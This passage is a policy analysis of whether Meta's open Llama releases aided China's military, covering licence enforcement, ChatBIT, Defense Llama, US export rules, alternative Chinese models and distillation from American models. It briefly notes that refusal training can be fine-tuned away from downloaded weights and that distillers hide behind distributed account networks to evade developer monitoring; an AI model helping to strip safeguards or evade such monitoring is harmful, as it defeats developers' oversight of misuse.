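The ChatBIT team started from LLaMA-13B, so the original LLaMA licence applied. That licence ruled out the project both because the model was for military use and because the first author's university, the Beijing Institute of Technology, has been on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted entities since December 2020. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use was contrary to its acceptable use policy, although the first LLaMA had no such policy.

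If the team used a leaked copy, its members may never have clicked "I Accept", but that would not have helped them legally, because the licence treats use as agreement and gives no rights to anyone who disagrees. The researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2, whose use policy also forbade military applications.

None of this was technically enforced, and according to Meta's FAQ, the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what it answers. Meta did require contact details from people who downloaded Llama 2 through its Hugging Face page, but anyone could give a false name or get a copy from someone else. The only safeguard that stays with the file is the model's training to refuse certain requests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training of this kind, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing.

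Meta therefore relies on other people to notice violations, and its Llama 3 policy gives an email address for reporting them. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper that named the base model, and a military unit that published nothing would have run little risk of being discovered.

Meta has weak remedies even for a documented breach. It can end the licence and demand that the user delete the files, but this is likely to have little effect on someone who has already ignored the licence. It could sue in California, where the licences require all disputes to be heard. But an institute of the PLA would probably claim immunity as part of a foreign state, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American judgment against its own military. Meta would also struggle to show what it had lost, since it charged nothing for the model. There is no public sign that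 it has sued anyone over these projects.

### US export rules and published weights

A government has stronger powers than a licensor, but US export rules have not restricted published weights. The rules control transfers of goods and non-public technology, and once anyone can download a file, there is no particular transfer to approve. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after publication.

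In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first controls on model weights themselves, requiring a licence to export those of the most advanced closed models. The controls did not apply to weights freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some weights that foreign developers produced abroad using American chips.

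The rule also required a developer to compare its closed model with published open-weight models to see whether the control applied, according to National Law Review. A strong open release by Meta could therefore have freed other companies' weaker closed models from the licence requirement.

The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, and Commerce has now formally repealed it, as *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported in December. BIS (2026) says its newest rule, from November, is meant to stop foreign customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That could make it harder for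 a Chinese developer to pretrain a large model, but it will hardly affect a fine-tuning job that needs only tens of dollars' worth of computing.

In June 2026, however, Commerce applied export law to models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Mayer Brown considers it novel to treat a model as a controlled item, and notes that BIS had for years told companies that remote access to software was not an export. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US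 lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Meta could not have obeyed such an order for Llama, so a government that wanted to keep an open-weight model from foreign users would have to act before its release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

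A licensing system for releases would also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any such system should include free-speech protections either way.

### Builders that follow the terms

Llama's licence may be nearly worthless against a foreign military, but a company has more to lose by breaching it. Its customers may ask where its software comes from, and its cloud provider can close its account. If it ever seeks a buyer, that buyer's lawyers will go through its licences.

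Companies take the terms seriously enough to write them into their procedures. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* explains the user limit, the required notices and the restrictions that also apply to derivatives. The security company CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) warned that LLaMA and its derivative Vicuna were available only for non-commercial purposes. These documents are evidence that companies read the terms, but not that the terms changed what anyone built.

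LLaMA's research-only licence gave developers a reason to create alternatives. In April 2023, the start-up Together and several research groups began RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA openly, partly because they wanted a comparable model for commercial use. They rebuilt the training data from Meta's description and then pretrained smaller models of their own. These alternatives were available to everyone, including people Meta would not have approved.

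Meta's licence requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". Nvidia followed this rule with Llama-Nemotron. DeepSeek's name for its own derivatives, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, credits Meta's model but does not begin with "Llama". Nvidia had good reason to be careful because it sells to most of the world's large technology companies and works closely with Meta. DeepSeek had less reason, and Meta does not appear to have objected publicly to the name.

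The hosting rule for Muse Spark Open is probably easier to enforce than the military ban. A hosting company has to advertise its service, so Meta can see which models it offers, and a company with $20 million in revenue is worth suing. Meta's commercial terms are generally aimed at such businesses, whereas the users covered by the military ban may operate in secret.

### The exception for American and allied forces

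On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story about ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) extended the permission to private companies that support these agencies and named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. Nick Clegg was then Meta's president of global affairs.

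The announcement came three days after the Reuters story, but Meta must have made most of the arrangements earlier. Lockheed Martin had already added Llama to its internal AI system for writing code and analysing data. Oracle was using it to condense maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose aircraft faults faster. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on their secure government clouds. The story may still have affected when Meta chose to publish.

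Meta kept the military ban in its standard terms and made exceptions to it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), published five months after Clegg's announcement, still contained the ban. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if its policy forbids their intended use, and promises to consider each request. A contractor therefore depends on Meta's goodwill, which may be uncomfortable for a company planning a decades-long weapons programme. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions no exception for American forces.

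Meta gave similar permission from the start to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. In September 2025 Meta extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions.

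The exception is also the clearest sign that the ban had some effect, because American contractors would not have needed permission if they had been willing to ignore the terms. Until November 2024, the licence put the United States at a slight disadvantage, since its contractors had to respect a rule that PLA-linked researchers could break without consequences.

### Defense Llama

The best-known system built under this arrangement is Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that the data company Scale AI fine-tuned for national security work. Scale AI announced it on the same day that Meta announced its exception. The company said the training material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Defense Llama was available only in controlled US government environments, through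 Scale AI's platform Donovan.

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists planning military operations and analysing an adversary's vulnerabilities among the uses of Scale AI's model. Those tasks are closer to combat than anything ChatBIT's developers tested, though they resemble the uses those developers hoped for in future. Both teams used broadly the same method, fine-tuning one of Meta's models on specialised military text. Scale AI had a newer base model and, presumably, much better access to official documents and military users.

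Later that month, The Intercept reported on a Scale AI advertisement in which a user asked which bombs an aircraft could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting harm to the surroundings, and the chatbot recommended several. Weapons and targeting experts told The Intercept that the answer was worthless, partly because planners start from the purpose of a strike and a detailed study of the target, not from a general question about buildings. Scale AI had chosen this example to impress buyers, though an advertisement is weak evidence of how a system performs.

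Fortune (2024) pointed out that Meta was an investor in Scale AI, so Meta stood to gain if the product sold. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work.

Little is publicly known about how American forces have used Defense Llama since its launch, or how accurate it is. Outsiders who doubt ChatBIT because its tests were weak have at least as much reason to be cautious about Defense Llama. Secrecy is normal for such systems, and the lack of public results does not prove that the model failed. But without those results, nobody outside the government can say whether Meta's exception gave the United States a useful military tool.

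### The argument that open release helps American security

Clegg's main argument for openness rested on his expectation that the world would settle on a common open standard for AI, as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. Factories, banks and public infrastructure would then run on that standard. If it were American, the United States and its allies would have more influence over it and would benefit from improvements made by thousands of outside developers, advantages that would go to a rival if the standard came from China.

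The obvious objection is that a PLA institute can download the same model as an American contractor, along with most of the improvements that outside developers publish. Clegg's announcement didn't mention the Chinese military projects that Reuters had just reported. He could have answered that the United States gains more than its rivals from a shared model because its forces also have better chips and more computing power. That may well be true, but the argument gets weaker as China's own industry improves.

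His argument is stronger for countries that belong to neither side. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that wants a model on its own computers will choose an American one only if a competitive open model is available, and Chinese models have since taken the lead. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg now blames US restrictions for helping foreign laboratories.

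American forces, however, did not need Llama to be public, because Meta could have supplied the weights to the Pentagon and its contractors under a private agreement. Anthropic took a similar approach in the same month, when it offered its closed Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* also reports. Public release did bring contractors a large supply of free software and engineers who already knew the model. But Meta could have secured most of the benefits of US military use, such as aircraft maintenance and Defense Llama, without giving the weights to anyone else.

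## Whether the builders had other models to use

Defenders of Meta's releases can argue that the Chinese military researchers would have done much the same work with some other model. The argument needs four premises:

1. Other base models were available when the builder started work.
2. At least one of them was good enough for the task.
3. Using that model instead of Llama would have cost little extra time or money.
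4. That model would have appeared at about the same date if Meta had never released Llama.

If all four are true of a builder, Meta's release was a case of substitution. If any of them is false, the builder gained some time from Llama:

time gained = max(0, T + D − s) + c

Here s is the date when the builder started, T is the date when an adequate alternative came out, D is how much later that alternative would have come out without Llama, and c is the extra work of using the alternative. T is easy to look up. D is much harder to estimate and is often missing from the argument.

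### The alternatives, 2022 to 2024

The table lists the main open-weight models that a Chinese builder could have used. For comparison, the original LLaMA-13B scored 28.5% on the Chinese exam C-Eval.

| Released | Model and developer | Parameters (billions) | Chinese ability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience (an international research project) | Up to 176 | About a sixth of its training text was Chinese | Commercial use allowed, with a list of banned uses |
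| March 2023 | ChatGLM-6B, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | 6 | C-Eval 38.9 | Research only at first; no military use |
| May 2023 | Falcon, Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | 7 and 40 | Very little | Apache 2.0, so any purpose |
| June and July 2023 | Baichuan, Baichuan (Beijing) | 7 and 13 | C-Eval 42.8 and 52.4 | Commercial use allowed, on application for the larger model |
| From August 2023 | Qwen, Alibaba | 7 and 14, then 72 | C-Eval 72.1 (14B) | Free for companies with up to 100 million monthly users |
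| September 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mistral (Paris) | 7 | Little | Apache 2.0 |
| November 2023 | Yi, 01.AI | 6 and 34 | C-Eval 81.4 (34B) | Free for research; commercial use on application |
| November 2023 (paper in January 2024) | DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek | 7 and 67 | C-Eval 66.1 (67B) | Commercial use allowed; no military use |
| June and September 2024 | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Alibaba | 0.5 to 72 | C-Eval 91.0 (Qwen2 72B) | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |

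The C-Eval team measured the ChatGLM-6B score without worked examples in the prompt. The other scores are the developers' own, and most come from tests with such examples, so a gap of a few points means little. The later scores may also be inflated, because C-Eval had been public since May 2023 and developers could train on similar questions. Even so, the difference between 28.5% and 72.1% is far too large to come from test conditions.

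Builders had few models to choose from at the start of 2023. BLOOM was trained on plenty of Chinese text but was weak for its size, and LLaMA-13B scored higher on the English exam MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters. Falcon and Mistral had the same main drawback as LLaMA for a Chinese builder, because their developers had trained them mostly on English and other European languages. The choice then widened quickly. According to Qwen's release notes, Qwen2 came out on 6 June 2024 and Qwen2.5 on 19 September. With Qwen2.5, Alibaba added versions with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so builders could find a model to fit almost any hardware.

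The licences probably made little difference to military builders. Zhipu's licence for ChatGLM-6B and DeepSeek's first licence banned military use, much as Meta's did. Researchers who had ignored Meta's ban had no obvious reason to respect a Chinese company's, and a Chinese company could have given them permission privately. The arms manufacturer NORINCO applied for a patent on a military model based on ChatGLM.

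### Whether they were good enough

ChatBIT's makers wanted a model that could answer questions about military subjects. ChatGLM-6B scored about ten points higher than LLaMA-13B on C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark, but lower on MMLU, which is in English, with about 41% against 47%. With half as many parameters, it could also store fewer facts. An analyst who mostly reads American websites might reasonably have preferred LLaMA, but ChatGLM-6B was at least as good for work in Chinese.

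Zhang's team chose LLaMA anyway, which is some evidence that it suited them better, but we can't tell by how much. They may have picked it because so many people had already published instructions for fine-tuning it. Other builders in the same industry had the same options and chose differently. The contractor DataExa, for example, had both Llama and ChatGLM on its platform but used ChatGLM for its intelligence chatbot. Builders tend to split like this when no option is much better than the others.

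Other military papers used later and larger Llama models. NORINCO's proposal for war games, from August 2024, involved the largest Llama 2. By November 2023 a Chinese team could have used Yi-34B or the 72-billion-parameter Qwen instead. The National University of Defense Technology named Code Llama 7B in its patent application of October 2024, almost a year after DeepSeek released a family of programming models. Judging by public test scores, none of these projects needed Llama at the time of publication. Nobody has compared the models on jamming, war games or satellite images, and the scores might be a poor guide to how well they perform those tasks.

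### How long ChatBIT's makers would have waited

The ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024, but it is not publicly known when the team started work. It probably started no earlier than 3 March 2023, when LLaMA leaked. How long the team would have had to wait for an equal base model depends on when it started and on what counts as equal.

| Standard | Model that met it | Available | Wait from 3 March 2023 | Wait from January 2024 |
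|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better in Chinese | ChatGLM-6B | 14 March 2023 | 11 days | None |
| Same size, better in Chinese and English | Baichuan-13B | 11 July 2023 | About 4 months | None |
| Slightly larger, far better in Chinese | Qwen-14B | 25 September 2023 | About 7 months | None |

Qwen-14B was well beyond LLaMA-13B, so the middle row is the fairest upper limit. Baichuan-13B scored about 52% on both MMLU and C-Eval, beating LLaMA-13B on each. A team without Llama would therefore have waited up to four months for an equal base, if the alternatives had still come out on schedule. Commey's illustrative model assumes an average wait of about a year for a sophisticated adversary, which looks too long for a model of LLaMA-13B's quality.

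Baichuan-13B came out eleven months before the paper, so waiting four months for it need not have delayed publication. A team that started later, on Qwen-14B, could well have published at the same time with a better model. If Llama's early release helped ChatBIT's makers, it was mostly by letting them start practising sooner.

### The cost of changing bases

A builder who moves to another base model has to train again. A LoRA correction BA, for example, only works when added to the matrix W it was trained with, and another model has different matrices, often of a different size. The builder can keep the training examples, which usually took more work to prepare than the training did. Moving ChatBIT to another base would have meant some reformatting of its 100,000 dialogues and another training run, which would have cost tens or hundreds of dollars and probably taken a few days' work.

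A finished military product is harder to change, because somebody must test it again, approve it for secure networks and make it run on the available chips. Contractors have still switched base models. Haver describes TRS, a Chinese data company that launched its Tuotian model in June 2023. According to its annual report, TRS adopted a DeepSeek model as the foundation in April 2024 and had added DeepSeek-R1 by March 2025. The company says it has used Tuotian in more than 40 projects, and it lists the PLA's National Defense University and "multiple defense departments" among the customers for its intelligence version. DataExa switched from ChatGLM to Qwen, the model at the center of its patent application, in less than a year.

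Switching to another model would have been expensive for a builder like Nvidia, which reworked one Llama model using several times the computation that went into pretraining LLaMA-13B. No known Chinese military project used nearly that much computation on Llama.

### What the PLA asked for once Chinese models were strong

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the purchasing records of the PLA and the defence industry, most of them from March onwards. Some references came from the same documents, so the number of purchases is smaller. She found significantly fewer references to ChatGLM and Qwen. She also compiled a wider list of developers whose models had very likely gone into intelligence tools, including Meta, OpenAI and BigScience from abroad and DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Zhipu and Alibaba from China.

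Reuters found a similar pattern when it reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Its story, which the Taipei Times carried in October 2025, reports signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and of Qwen in one. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this claim, and the speed does not show whether the assessments were good.

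Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. They note that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny part of its purchases. PLA researchers explained the choice by saying that DeepSeek's models need less computing power, run on Huawei's chips and reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers. Llama could not have reduced that dependence however well it performed, so the PLA's preference for DeepSeek in 2025 was partly political.

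Some PLA experts had doubts about DeepSeek too. Cheung and Lau report complaints about unstable answers and over-aggressive target assignments, and an opinion that R1 is too big for small drones and the "more compact" V3 suits them better. V3 can't be more compact, since DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model and both have 671 billion parameters. Perhaps the experts were thinking of the small distilled models that DeepSeek published alongside R1.

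*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers the largest set of records, more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues mention requests for DeepSeek's models, whereas Haver dates the first DeepSeek document she found to February 2025. Probably either the two studies searched different records or there were few early requests. Probasco and colleagues stress that a request does not show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it.

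In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* extended this work to later requests, which also covered models from Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. In August 2025, one PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. ChatBIT's makers had hoped their model would do many of these tasks. By then, a unit could order such a system from a supplier instead of fine-tuning a foreign model itself.

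One of the requests McFaul and Bresnick describe may involve Llama. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors for modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's own early model had 67 billion parameters, so the name best fits DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people use open models, lists it among the ten most downloaded models of its size. McFaul and Bresnick don't identify the model, so this is only a likely reading. If it is correct, some of the demand for DeepSeek was demand for a Llama derivative. The laboratory could still have managed without it, because the Qwen-based model that DeepSeek trained on the same examples performed about as well.

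These records are strong evidence that the PLA did not need Llama from 2025 on. They are weaker evidence about 2023, when Chinese models were less capable. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 in general chat quality as judged by users.

### Training on the answers of closed models

Military builders could also get help from American models with unpublished weights. Baptista reported in July 2026 that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents had found widespread distillation by researchers linked to the PLA. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

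The most detailed example comes from Unit 96941, a PLA unit in Beijing that works on intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers wanted a model that could handle sensitive military software but considered other companies' models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of program code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries the same Reuters story, also describes researchers at the North University of China who used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media. Haver had found an earlier case in a June 2024 patent application, in which an institute of the Academy of Military Science proposed using GPT-3.5 to fine-tune a model that turns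 news into data for strategic analysis.

The figure of 80 probably overstates how many projects drew on American models. In two of the cases that AsiaOne describes, researchers used distillation to shrink a model that recognises targets or processes images so that it would fit on a drone or other small hardware. AsiaOne does not connect either case with OpenAI or Anthropic, and engineers commonly use distillation this way. The GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku cases are more relevant, although both models were cheap and, by 2025, well behind their developers' best systems.

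Cheung argues that the researchers want the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to teach than the right answers. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 support the idea that such steps are valuable. But GPT-3.5 was never a strong reasoner, so the unit's project is a poor example of what Cheung describes.

Developers have more control over distillation than over downloaded weights, because the builder has to send questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can see them and close the account. Anthropic says that it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and that it monitors for violations. Builders sometimes get around these measures. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House committee on China, describes distillation campaigns that ran through distributed networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. Still, the developer has some chance to notice and respond,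 which Meta never had once someone had downloaded Llama.

A distiller also needs a model to train. Stanford made Alpaca by training LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers, and Unit 96941 used a Chinese model instead of LLaMA. If every developer had kept its weights private, the unit would have had to pretrain a model or get one from a Chinese company by agreement. If only Meta keeps its weights private, a builder loses access to Llama but can still download a Chinese base model, improve it with answers from a closed American model, and run the result offline.

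### What the counts of derivatives show

Builders outside the military also moved away from Llama. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading models on Hugging Face and counted the new derivatives of each. They identified derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the base model, and they excluded those with five or fewer downloads and copies converted only to run on home computers.

| Base family | Earlier share of new derivatives | Peak | February 2026 |
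|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | – | 57% (December 2023) | No more than 4% |
| Llama | 25% (November 2023) | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

Llama was never the base of most new derivatives, even in August 2024, the month after Llama 3.1 came out. At the end of 2023, three months after Mistral released its first model, Mistral's share was more than twice Llama's. Builders evidently changed bases readily when something better appeared, which supports the premise that switching is easy. The total was growing fast while Llama's share fell, so the fall does not mean that people stopped using Llama. Lambert and Brand count 476 million downloads of Llama by March 2026, against 942 million for Qwen, which had overtaken Llama in September 2025.

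Hugging Face published newer figures in August 2026. According to Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama had, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. In the first seven months of the year, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or around 40,000 in all, which is more than Llama's total.

Alibaba itself claims higher figures, with more than 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion downloads for the year so far. Alibaba also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope, which may explain part of the gap. On either count Qwen is far ahead of Meta, whose models had 227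 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026. These totals can't be compared directly with Lambert and Brand's, which cover fewer models, so it is safer to compare model families within one source.

None of these counts would include a private military derivative. A derivative is counted only if its builder uploads it to Hugging Face and names its base, and a military laboratory would keep the file on its own network. The laboratory's download of the base model might be counted once, and Lambert and Brand note that even a large deployment can count as a single download. If the laboratory got its copy from ModelScope, a colleague or the 2023 leak, the download count would not include it.

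The military records also rank the models differently from the public counts, so estimating one from the other is risky. Qwen has far more public derivatives than DeepSeek, yet Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders and Qwen in one. A likely reason, from Lambert and Brand, is that Qwen's lead comes from small models, which hobbyists and researchers fine-tune, while DeepSeek leads among the very large models that people mostly run as they are. A military unit that buys a finished system may care more about the very large models.

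Counting research papers is another way to measure model use, and it would include a project like ChatBIT. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models in their research between 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and fell to 8.6% in 2026, when Qwen's reached 22.0%. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Strong domestic models have reduced the use of foreign ones in Chinese research, but 15.0% of the Chinese papers still used an open-weight model from elsewhere.

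### Alternatives that Llama helped to create

The evidence so far favours the substitution argument, but that argument assumes the alternatives would have been available without Llama. Yet several of them had similar designs. Baichuan described its 7-billion-parameter model as having the same design as LLaMA, and the first Yi, Qwen and DeepSeek models also started from designs close to Llama's. If a defender of Meta says that the PLA could have used Qwen, a critic can reply that without Llama, Qwen might have come later or been worse. Qwen's existence therefore does not show that Llama made no difference.

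Developers can depend on Llama in ways that don't involve its weights. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-wrote Meta's first LLaMA paper, and they would have taken that experience with them even if Meta had kept every file private. A developer may also have trained its model independently but published the weights only because Meta had made that normal, or because it needed to compete with a free product. For a builder who wants a model to download, the decision to publish matters as much as the decision to train. Alibaba's reasons for publishing Qwen are hard to establish from outside.

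The objection does not apply to at least two alternatives, BLOOM and ChatGLM-6B, for which D is zero or very close to it. BigScience released BLOOM seven months before LLaMA. ChatGLM-6B came out 18 days after Meta announced LLaMA, too soon for LLaMA to have influenced it much. The Tsinghua group behind ChatGLM-6B had its own design and had already made the weights of a larger model, GLM-130B, available to researchers in August 2022.

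This is enough for the conclusion about ChatBIT to hold if ChatGLM-6B counts as an adequate base. If only Baichuan-13B is adequate, the conclusion depends on when the team started. If it started in January 2024, almost six months after Baichuan-13B appeared, the absence of Llama would have delayed the team only if Llama had sped up Baichuan-13B's release by more than six months. If the team started in March 2023, it would have had to wait four months for Baichuan-13B even with Llama available, and each month by which Llama sped up the release would add a month to that wait.

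The objection is much stronger for the systems the PLA has sought since 2025. ChatGLM-6B could replace LLaMA-13B, but not DeepSeek-R1. If Llama had brought DeepSeek's progress forward by six months, the PLA would have got a far more capable model six months sooner. That would be a larger gain than anything ChatBIT is likely to have given it, and no military paper or tender would have mentioned Llama. The size of Llama's contribution to China's military may therefore depend less on who fine-tuned its weights than on how quickly companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would have progressed without it.

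## Whether Llama sped up rival developers' own progress

A Chinese company could have gained from Llama without publishing a derivative, if working with Llama helped it build strong models of its own sooner. The argument that this happened on a large scale depends on four claims: Chinese developers relied on Llama in 2023 and early 2024; this saved them time; the time saved carried over to models they later trained themselves, such as DeepSeek-R1; and no other model or published research would have saved them as much.

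Outsiders can often tell that a company used Llama, but it is harder to tell how much time this saved. The best evidence would be the company's internal records, which companies seldom publish.

### The warning to Premier Li Qiang

In March 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, saw a presentation at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation, and state television showed slides from it. According to the South China Morning Post, the presentation warned of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because developers had built most Chinese language models on Llama.

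Semafor attributed this warning to researchers at the academy, but the broadcaster did not name the author. The slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, which confirmed it was present during the tour. Zhipu makes ChatGLM, which did not start from Llama, so it stood to benefit if the premier believed its competitors depended on an American firm. However, Zhipu also knew the industry well, and the claim may still be true.

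The presentation's "most" counts every model equally, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models were built on Llama. The South China Morning Post reported that there were more than 200 Chinese language models on the market. Fine-tuning a small Llama model could cost tens of dollars, while pretraining a model the size of Yi-34B cost millions, so derivatives would probably outnumber original models in any such count. If 150 of the 200 were fine-tuned Llamas, the presentation would be correct even if the ten strongest all had their own weights. Yi-34B, Qwen and DeepSeek LLM, which were among the strongest open Chinese models at the time, did have their own.

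The presentation also covered problems that Llama could not solve. China had dozens of home-grown chips with different supporting software, which made training models with 100 billion parameters "very unstable".

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), is a more neutral source. They write that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama and its architecture, and appear to support this with links to two cases. Cui and colleagues used Meta's weights for their Chinese LLaMA models, while 01.AI used only Llama's design for Yi-34B, which led to a dispute. Neither case is an example of a company that practised on Llama's weights and then trained a leading model of its own, which is the evidence the acceleration argument most needs.

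There is therefore good evidence that developers relied on Llama early on, if copying its design counts as reliance. Developers also commonly used its weights, but there is less evidence that the companies that later led the field did so.

### Wynn-Williams's testimony about DeepSeek

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, made a much stronger claim on 9 April 2025. She told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. Most of her testimony concerned Facebook's attempts to enter the Chinese market, and she offered the senators internal documents about those attempts.

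She had no such inside knowledge of Llama, because she left the company in 2017, more than five years before Meta released the first version. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, asked her whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, she replied that it had been "widely reported that the DeepSeek model is in part based on LLAMA". She was repeating press reports, which are no more reliable because she repeated them under oath.

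Those reports may have confused R1 with the smaller models that DeepSeek published alongside it. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that DeepSeek made two of these by fine-tuning Llama on R1's answers, but built R1 itself on DeepSeek V3. R1 had to exist before anyone could train Llama on its answers, so in this case Llama's users learned from DeepSeek.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, makes a similar mistake when it states in a table that R1 "was built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 base architectures". That description probably refers to the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which the same table also covers. It would have been accurate to say that DeepSeek's first general-purpose model had a design close to Llama's.

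Wynn-Williams also said that Facebook began briefing Chinese officials on AI and other technologies as early as 2015, and she drew "a straight line" from the briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama. She was at the company then, so her account of the briefings deserves more weight. But the subjects she listed, such as facial recognition, photo tagging and data centres, have little to do with training a language model. Zhang's team could have made ChatBIT without any briefing, because it needed only the weights file from Meta.

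Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said that it did not operate its services in China, according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. Neither statement deals with DeepSeek. Directly after the DeepSeek allegation, CBS News printed an older comment by Meta spokesperson Andy Stone that Chinese companies were releasing open models "as fast, or faster, than US ones". The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* makes clear that Stone was responding to the 2024 Reuters story about researchers linked to the PLA, though readers of the CBS News article could take his comment for Meta's answer to the DeepSeek allegation.

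Stone's comment would not refute the acceleration argument anyway, because one would expect rapid Chinese releases whether Llama had helped Chinese companies a great deal or they had never needed it.

### What practice on Llama could save

EleutherAI's defence of 01.AI includes the best general argument against the idea that Llama saved rival developers much work. A company that wants its own model has to collect and clean a dataset, write software to train on its own processors, and employ engineers who can keep a large computing cluster running. Meta described Llama 2's training data in only a few sentences and did not release the training code, so 01.AI still had to do all this work. EleutherAI concludes that the release did not let other teams build a competitor for free "any more than they already could".

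That is good reason to think 01.AI did not receive a finished product, but a partial saving can still matter. After pretraining, a developer has to collect example answers, run preference training, test the result and make it cheap to operate. A team can practise all of these on somebody else's model while its own is still in pretraining. Doing so is probably the largest saving that Llama's weights could offer a company that intended to train its own model.

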